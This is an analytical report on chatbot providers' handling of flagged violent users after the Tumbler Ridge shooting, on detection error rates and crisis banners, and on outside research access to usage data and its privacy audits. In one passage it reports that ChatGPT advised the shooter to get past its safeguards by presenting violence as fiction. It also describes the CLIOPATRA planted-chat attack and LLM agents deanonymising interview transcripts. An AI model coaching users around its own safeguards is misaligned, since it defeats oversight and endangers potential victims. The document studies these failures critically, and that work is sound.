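In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a later lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Reviewers examined the account and OpenAI banned it. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026).

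*Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered referring the shooter's account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that it did not meet the threshold for referral. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

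Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it did not detect her. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in the town of Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and a member of staff at a local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and gave it to the police.

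Detection and the first human review had therefore both worked in June. The decision about whom to tell failed, as did the later attempt to recognise the same person on a new account. Collecting more data on everyone else would not have fixed the first failure. The ban may have made the second worse, because anyone reviewing the new account would not have known about the old one.

In the same letter, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the June account if it discovered the account today. The new criteria will also catch people who talk vaguely about violence and never act. Nobody has shown what the police would have done with a referral, or whether it would have prevented the shooting.

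The letter also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of repeat offenders. In March, the minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to re-examine previously flagged cases under the new criteria. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Such a review could cover only cases whose records OpenAI still had. Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. DW reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

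### Whether a provider has a duty to warn

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and 30 people who had been at the school sued in September. The newer complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that its global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, denies this, saying that the head of that team had no part in the original decision and that public relations played no role.

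British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI on 21 September. Their case centres on a duty to warn, which no court has ever applied to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). Since the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California courts have recognised that a psychotherapist may have to protect someone a patient threatens. On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it has no "special duty to warn", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Days earlier, a judge had refused to keep the shooter's chats entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

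The comparison with a therapist is imperfect because a therapist has met the patient and can ask more questions, while OpenAI's reviewers work from a transcript and may not know whether it is fiction. But they read this transcript and found it serious enough to ban the user, which weakens the argument that OpenAI merely passed text along.

In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데*, the Korean lawyer 정 (2026) points out that a company that looks for danger may end up with more liability than one that never looks, and may also face a privacy claim if it reports someone. 정 recommends settling in advance who makes the decision and on what criteria, and keeping a record that nobody can alter. A court could then judge whether the company followed a reasonable process, which would be fairer than judging the outcome alone and would give the company less reason to stop looking.

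In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would create a digital safety regulator. Chatbot operators would have to tell the regulator what criteria, "if any", they use to decide whether to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury. They would also have to report how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The bill's sections on chatbots do not require operators to notify anyone.

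The law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, had argued for roughly this approach. He wants companies to publish their standards and annual totals, and worries that compulsory reporting would encourage them to watch users more closely. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require reports of violent threats. He told Bond that the only people checking the safety systems are those who profit from them. Published criteria would let outsiders challenge bad rules, but would not show whether staff had ignored the rules in a particular case, as the plaintiffs allege.

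As of 5 December, the bill was before a parliamentary committee, with one day of testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reported that British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked the federal government to make AI companies accountable by changing the Criminal Code.

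### Eight million false alarms a week

If 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, that is 1.2 million people. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

true flags = 800 million × 0.0015 × 0.95 ≈ 1.1 million

false flags = 800 million × 0.9985 × 0.01 ≈ 8.0 million

About one flag in eight is right. If reviewers read one chat for each flag, they would read 9.1 million a week. At 200 chats each a day, five days a week, that would take about 9,100 full-time reviewers, who would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of people who were not at risk.

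The provider could have a second, more careful model reread the flagged chats first. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones.

| | People at risk | Other people | Share of flags that are right | Chats for reviewers each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first detector | 1,140,000 | 7,988,000 | 12% | 9.1 million |
| After the second model | 1,026,000 | 399,000 | 72% | 1.4 million |

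Reviewers now read 85% fewer chats, but the system misses 174,000 people at risk instead of 60,000. The improvement also depends on the second model not repeating the first one's mistakes. If both flag song lyrics as confessions, for example, the second might keep half of the false flags. Only one flag in five would be correct, and reviewers would have 5 million chats to read.

Planned attacks are much rarer than suicidal thoughts, so a far larger share of the people flagged by the same detectors would be flagged by mistake. Suppose 80 of the 800 million users are planning an attack in a given week. With the same error rates, the two models would flag 68 of them and 400,000 other people for human review. If the reviewers then referred 90% of the planners and only 1% of the others to the police, the police would receive about 61 correct referrals and 4,000 mistaken ones every week.

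OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 15 a week. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The low number suggests that OpenAI is selective, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI refers the right people. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many cases reviewers considered and how many referrals the police found credible. Bill C-34 calls for reporting the number of notifications, but not what the police found.

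### Objections to reporting users

People may stop confiding in chatbots if they think they could be reported. If a tenth of the 1.2 million people at risk each week hid their thoughts for this reason, 120,000 people a week might never be shown a helpline. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many users were angry when OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might contact the police, but their anger isn't evidence that they changed what they typed.

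Better evidence comes from other services. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in 2013. Looking up an article is different from confiding in a chatbot, and people may care less about a company's reviewers than about a spy agency. Still, some people would very likely become more guarded. OpenAI's separate treatment of suicidal users should help if those users know about it and believe it.

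People planning violence have more reason to disguise what they type. ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, according to a Mother Jones article described in The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The article does not describe its sources. If attackers do this often, a provider has to treat fiction with more suspicion, and crime novelists will set off more false alarms.

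A mistaken referral can also do serious harm. Officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental-health crisis knowing little more than a few alarming sentences, and the person who typed them may not be the account's owner. Geist warns that if the threshold is too low, users could face "police investigations or worse". Local knowledge might prevent some of these mistakes. Solomon said OpenAI would bring Canadian privacy, mental-health and police experts into the review of high-risk Canadian cases, according to Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026). Where a town has a mental-health team, a provider could also ask for that team instead of armed officers.

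Mistakes may fall more heavily on some groups. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 3% of users who write in a dialect it handles badly and 1% of everyone else. If the dialect's users are a tenth of the total, they will receive a quarter of all false flags. An overall error rate of 1.2% would hide this, so the provider should measure the rate for these users separately. Speakers of the dialect should label the sample used to measure it, because reviewers who do not know the dialect may repeat the detector's mistakes.

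Governments may also want to expand what companies report. Once a company has reviewers and a way to contact the police directly, a government could ask it to report drug use or plans for an illegal protest. Geist notes that a duty to report private writing would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. An Epoch Times article on Bill C-34's AI provisions argues that vague obligations and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor more, even without a duty to report.

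Supporters of reporting can reply that a narrow duty to report child sexual abuse material already exists. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with known abuse images. The duty is a good precedent for writing a short list of what must be reported into law. But it is a poor guide to how accurate reports based on conversations would be, because there is no database of known intentions to check them against.

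### Responses that stay in the conversation

A provider can respond to many flags without showing the chat to anyone. Anthropic runs a classifier on active Claude.ai conversations, and if it detects possible suicidal thoughts, the app shows a banner with helplines for the user's region. If the user dismisses the banner, it doesn't reappear for about two hours. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, whether a user seeks help doesn't affect their account, and the helplines receive nothing from the chat. The banner also links to a free tool from the nonprofit Koko for writing a safety plan, which is a short list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to call.

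Anthropic deliberately accepts false alarms with the banner, which can appear when someone is writing a story about suicide or asking how to help a friend. Showing eight million unnecessary banners a week would annoy some people, but having reviewers read that many conversations unnecessarily would expose users' private lives. A provider can therefore use the same classifier with a low threshold for the banner and a much higher one for human review.

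A company can also respond to a signal by changing what its model will say. When recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT is to become more cautious with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI is working on applying the stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without such signs. Software can check earlier chats for warning signs without a person reading them.

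Bill C-34 would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available right then. A service with 10 million weekly users in Canada and a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly interrupt about 100,000 people a week. Even a correct interruption could feel like a rejection to someone who had just admitted wanting to die. Anthropic instead designs Claude to stay supportive while encouraging the user to talk to other people.

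A provider could test which approach works better by randomly varying the message's wording or timing and counting how many people open the helpline page. It would need only totals for each version. But opening the page does not show that someone called, or that the call helped, so the provider would also have to survey volunteers.

These responses suit suicidal users best, because the person who sees the message is the one in danger. They offer much less to the potential victims of an attack. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had turned down over 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and had suggested professional help over 500 times. The figures serve OpenAI's interests and do not include how often ChatGPT gave her what she wanted. But if they are right, the suggestions to get help did not stop her.

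## Giving outside researchers access to usage data

OpenAI chose which figures about Van Rootselaar's chats to give the court, and AI companies have the same freedom with nearly all statistics on how people use their models. They decide what to ask, whose chats to include and whether to publish the answer. A company can mislead people this way without publishing a false number. Suppose loneliness among a chatbot's users isn't changing, and the company measures it every quarter. By chance, about half of the measurements will show a small improvement. If the company publishes only those, loneliness will appear to be falling.

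Companies sometimes publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic, for example, reported the rise in potentially disempowering conversations described earlier. But outsiders can't tell which other questions it asked or which it avoided.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced the results of a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude, and Anthropic collected the data for them. Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

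### How the pilot worked

The groups were the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic already had relationships with all of them and trusted them to handle the problems of a pilot. That is a sensible way to start, but it means Anthropic hasn't yet opened its data to its harshest critics.

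Each group wrote questions for Clio and received only its totals and cluster descriptions. After a trial run on the public WildChat collection, the groups could revise their questions once more before Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions. Anthropic ran each study on a separate random sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied chats on Claude.ai. METR studied Claude Code conversations from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

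Anthropic left all Team, Enterprise and API customers out of the sample, so the findings about work come from people with personal accounts. The sample could include a contract that a freelancer drafted, but not one that a law firm drafted through its company account.

### What the teams found

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the Stanford results in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They had Claude sort tasks by how much harm a mistake could do. An ephemeral task is private and easy to undo, while a consequential one affects outsiders, is hard to undo or could do serious internal damage. The last column below converts their figures into shares of all conversations.

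| Kind of task | Share of conversations with a task | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | 44% | 29% |
| High-stakes | 12% | 8% |
| No task to act on | Not counted | 34% |

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. The Stanford figure is 56% of the conversations that contained a task, or about 37% of all conversations. Readers can correct the company's summary because the outside team published its own paper.

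The 56% also depends on how accurately Claude labelled the conversations. For each question, the Stanford team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand, then reworded the question until Claude's labels all matched theirs. That match is weak evidence of accuracy on other chats, because the team had fitted the wording to those ten. If Claude recognised 90% of consequential or high-stakes tasks but also put 30% of the lesser ones in those groups, a true share of 43% would come out as 56%.

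People led the work, with Claude assisting, in 72% of conversations. Claude worked alone or with minimal human input in 18%, though the share was 59% for making presentations. The sample excluded Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where Claude does more of the work by itself, so the 72% doesn't describe Claude use as a whole.

As the stakes rose, the average conversation grew from 6.5 turns to 12.4, and the share of people who used Claude's answer unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. But people were less likely to rework the answer on high-stakes tasks (52%) than on consequential ones (60%), and more likely to ask for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. A more reassuring explanation could also fit the figures, such as people asking what a contract clause means before deciding whether to sign. Researchers can't tell from the chats which explanation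 is right, since people may edit or discard an answer after they close the window.

About half of the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. In 42% of these cases, the user's vague request and Claude's misreading of it made each other worse. Friction often helped, particularly when users challenged Claude's reasoning, which led to a productive outcome 81.5% of the time. Claude judged which outcomes were productive, so this result needs checking against users' own views.

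The Stanford team also found that Claude taught in 67% of the conversations they could assess. The rate was similar across 19 countries, but users in countries that scored higher on an index of AI readiness were more likely to seek understanding (a correlation of 0.54) and less likely to use the answer as it stood (−0.46). With only 19 countries, these correlations are fairly uncertain, and they do little to explain why any individual learns or doesn't.

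Oxford and METR had not finished their papers when Anthropic announced the pilot, so their results are preliminary. The Oxford team found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, to push back when it refused or disagreed, and to be more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. These patterns don't show who influenced whom. Claude also rated both sides of each conversation from the same text, so if it reads a cheerful exchange as warm on both sides, some of the correlation may come from the rating.

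To estimate how much time coding agents save, METR compared Claude's guess at how long a job would have taken without AI with the time the job actually took. Newer models seemed to save more. METR tested the guesses against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. But correlation doesn't show that the guesses are the right size. If Claude guessed twice the true time for every job, the correlation would be perfect and the estimated speed-up would be twice the real one. A comparison between two models would be more reliable, provided that Claude's guesses erred by the same factor for both.

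METR's question overlapped with one of Anthropic's studies, which covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people. Such overlap is useful because a second team can reach a different answer from similar data.

### What Anthropic could check and remove

The agreements let Anthropic review the work to protect user privacy and its own confidential information, to catch information that would help people break its rules, and to check accuracy. The researchers were otherwise free to publish, including findings inconvenient for the company. The accuracy review is the easiest to abuse, since a company can call almost any unwelcome finding inaccurate. Anthropic says it used this review to request corrections to how the teams described its tool, and that the conclusions remained the researchers' own.

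Anthropic's staff read every cluster before handing it over. They redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters that came from open-ended questions, and told the researchers why. The affected clusters held between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations. Anthropic says it withheld descriptions of how users bypassed its safeguards but shared most other descriptions of misuse. Shao and colleagues describe the removed conversations more broadly, as ones that broke the usage policies.

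These removals could not have changed Stanford's main result much. If Anthropic removed 4.3% of the conversations and all of them were consequential, the true share of consequential conversations would be about 59% instead of 56%. If none were, it would be about 52%. But a review that removed 4% of conversations could remove most of the relevant cases from a study of how often people break the rules.

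Anthropic also removed one whole question from Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading descriptions. That is plausible, but the Oxford team could not check it because they could not read the chats.

METR had more access under a different arrangement, but could publish less of what it saw. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

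Anthropic used Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, to publish the exact outputs that researchers received in the usage pilot. They contain 2,077 rows and take up about 5.6 megabytes, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Other researchers can check the pilot teams' arithmetic and look for results the teams overlooked, but they can't ask new questions, because that would require going back to the chats.

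### The privacy audit

Before publishing the data, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify people from it. The auditors received the clusters and a threat model, a written account of the attacks a system should withstand. They had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more.

In Anthropic's threat model, the attacker is an outsider, the "motivated intruder" described earlier. The attacker succeeds by linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude, learning a sensitive fact about that person, or exposing a small, recognisable group or a company's secret plans. Narrowing the search to twenty people would matter if they all wanted advice on leaving their partners, but hardly at all if they only shared a liking for swimming.

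The auditors identified nobody and found no breach of the threat model. They linked one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated some of the project's distinctive phrases. The link exposed none of the project's users, since many unrelated people use it, but it showed that distinctive phrases can survive into the published text. Anthropic plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases and to run the auditors' linking method on future releases.

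The audit is decent evidence that an outsider would struggle to identify anyone from these results. It is weaker evidence about the tool itself, because Anthropic's staff had already read and cleaned the clusters, and they may become less careful as they do more studies. No one knows how many leaks the auditors would have missed. Anthropic could have measured this by planting leaks about invented people in the clusters and counting how many the auditors found.

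Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit left out attacks in which researchers or people they know plant chats, as in the CLIOPATRA attack, even though outside access gives them a motive to do so. They also argue that an audit is most informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than the most immediately practical one.

Anthropic had considered planted chats and malicious researchers only separately. It discounted the risk from planted chats partly because an attacker would not know the study's question, but a researcher would. It thought a malicious researcher could do little, because researchers never run the tool or see a chat, and because a trial on WildChat would reveal what their questions produce. But that trial would not expose planted chats, because they would be in Claude's traffic. Anthropic's human reviewers might notice something odd in the results, but Annamalai and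 colleagues also built a version of the attack that disguises the disease in the published description, and its answers were just as reliable.

The audit therefore does have the gap described in the objection, but this doesn't make the pilot's data unsafe. Random sampling still protects most people's chats, no matter who plants the fake ones. The gap will matter more if Anthropic admits many more researchers, as it hopes to, or accepts narrower studies. Anthropic could test the gap fairly cheaply by letting auditors design a study and plant chats aimed at an invented user in a copy of the system. At Clio's 2024 prices, analysing 250,000 chats would cost about $120.

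### Chats that researchers can read

Researchers who need to see the text have to get it from somewhere else. Each source gives up something.

| Source | Privacy | Whose use it shows | What outsiders control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company statistics | Text stays with the company | Whichever users the company includes | Nothing |
| Aggregates, as in the pilot | Text stays with the company | A random sample of consumer accounts | Questions and conclusions |
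| Public collections | Anyone can read the chats | People who accepted publication | Everything after collection |
| Donated chats | The researchers can read them | Volunteers | The whole study |
| Released interviews | Anyone can read the answers | People who agreed to an interview | Analysis, but not the questions |

WildChat is a dataset of chats from people who got free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to collect and publish them. Anyone can check a claim about these chats by reading them, without asking a company. But people who know that strangers may read their words will probably leave out private matters such as an affair or a debt. Anthropic says WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, which makes it a poor guide to how often people seek legal advice, for example. It suits work in which the mix of users matters less, such as testing whether a classifier labels sarcastic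 messages correctly.

Users can instead download their own chat history and donate it to researchers, who can read it, ask the user questions and follow what happens over months. The company does not have to take part. Donors can combine chats from several chatbots, which no single provider could do. The logs of delusional episodes mentioned earlier came from people who had experienced them.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) shows, on a small scale, the advantage of readable text. METR used transcripts from seven of its own staff, and software had to separate messages typed by a person from those generated by an AI agent, though the two can look the same. METR read 100 of the supposedly human messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes. It could not make that check on the 250,000 Claude Code conversations.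 However, seven employees of an AI research group are not typical programmers.

Recruiting more donors doesn't by itself make them representative of all users. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent and are three times as likely as others to donate. About 0.45% of donors will then show those signs, whether there are a thousand donors or a million. If shame instead makes these users less likely to donate, the rate among donors will be too low. A provider could help by publishing totals for all users, so that researchers could see how their donors differ and give more weight to underrepresented groups. This would correct only for differences that the totals measure.

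Donated chats can also contain other people's secrets. Researchers can keep the chats on a secure server and publish only their findings, which protects those people better than making the chats public would.

### Interviews that led back to the people who gave them

Chat logs rarely show what people did with an answer or how they felt about it afterwards. Anthropic built Anthropic Interviewer, which uses Claude to interview people about these things. In December 2025 the company published 1,250 interview transcripts, 125 of them from scientists, after redacting some details.

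Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, traced six of the scientists' interviews to particular publications. One model picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. Another searched the web for matching papers and listed reasons for and against each one. It matched seven interviews with very high confidence. Li checked these by hand and accepted six, which is a quarter of the 24 and about 5% of all the scientists. The paper discussed in the seventh interview was probably still under review, so that interview may become easier to trace once the paper is published.

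A match did not always identify the interviewee, because most papers have several authors. But some of the works were theses, which have only one. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes, so all 24 would have cost under $12. The models' safeguards did not prevent the matching, because asking for a paper that fits a description is an ordinary request.

The interview questions made the scientists easy to identify. Claude asked them to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output, and its follow-up questions drew out more detail. Removing a university's name does little to hide a scientist's identity if the method and the result remain. Some participants had also criticised colleagues or admitted to doubts about their own technical skills, which they might not have done under their own names.

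Li told Anthropic within a day of the release and suggested taking the data down, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson added in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* that the company follows strict procedures where people expect anonymity.

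In the interviews with the general workforce, Claude assured people that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic kept that promise in the narrow sense that it attributed nothing to anybody, but a participant could easily have understood it to mean that nobody else would be able to link their answers to them either. The problem matters more now because Anthropic's next interview study had nearly 81,000 participants, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*.

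### What to ask of a research programme

Readers should first find out who could have blocked the publication of an unwelcome result. Freedom to publish means less if the company picks only researchers it likes, so the company should publish its selection criteria and let rejected applicants challenge the decision. It should also report what share of results it withheld and why, and researchers should be free to disclose any disagreement.

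Readers can next check whether researchers tested the AI's labels on real chats from the same service. Without such a test, a large sample makes a percentage look more exact than it is. A few hundred volunteers could each let researchers read one conversation and compare their own labels with the AI's. With 400 conversations, the measured error rate would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points, although volunteers' chats may be easier to label than other people's.

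A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of and which users are missing. When a study claims that nobody could identify anyone in the data, the strength of that claim depends on whether the testers could plant chats, whether they knew the study's question, and whether the company had cleaned the data before they saw it.

Finally, people should know what they have agreed to when researchers use their data. Before interviewees consent to the release of an anonymous transcript, they should see an example of how somebody could trace one back to a person. They should also be able to remove passages after they consent. People whose chats are included in an aggregate study usually don't get this choice, but they should at least be able to find out that outside researchers may choose the study's questions and that the company may pass signs of misuse to its safety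 team.
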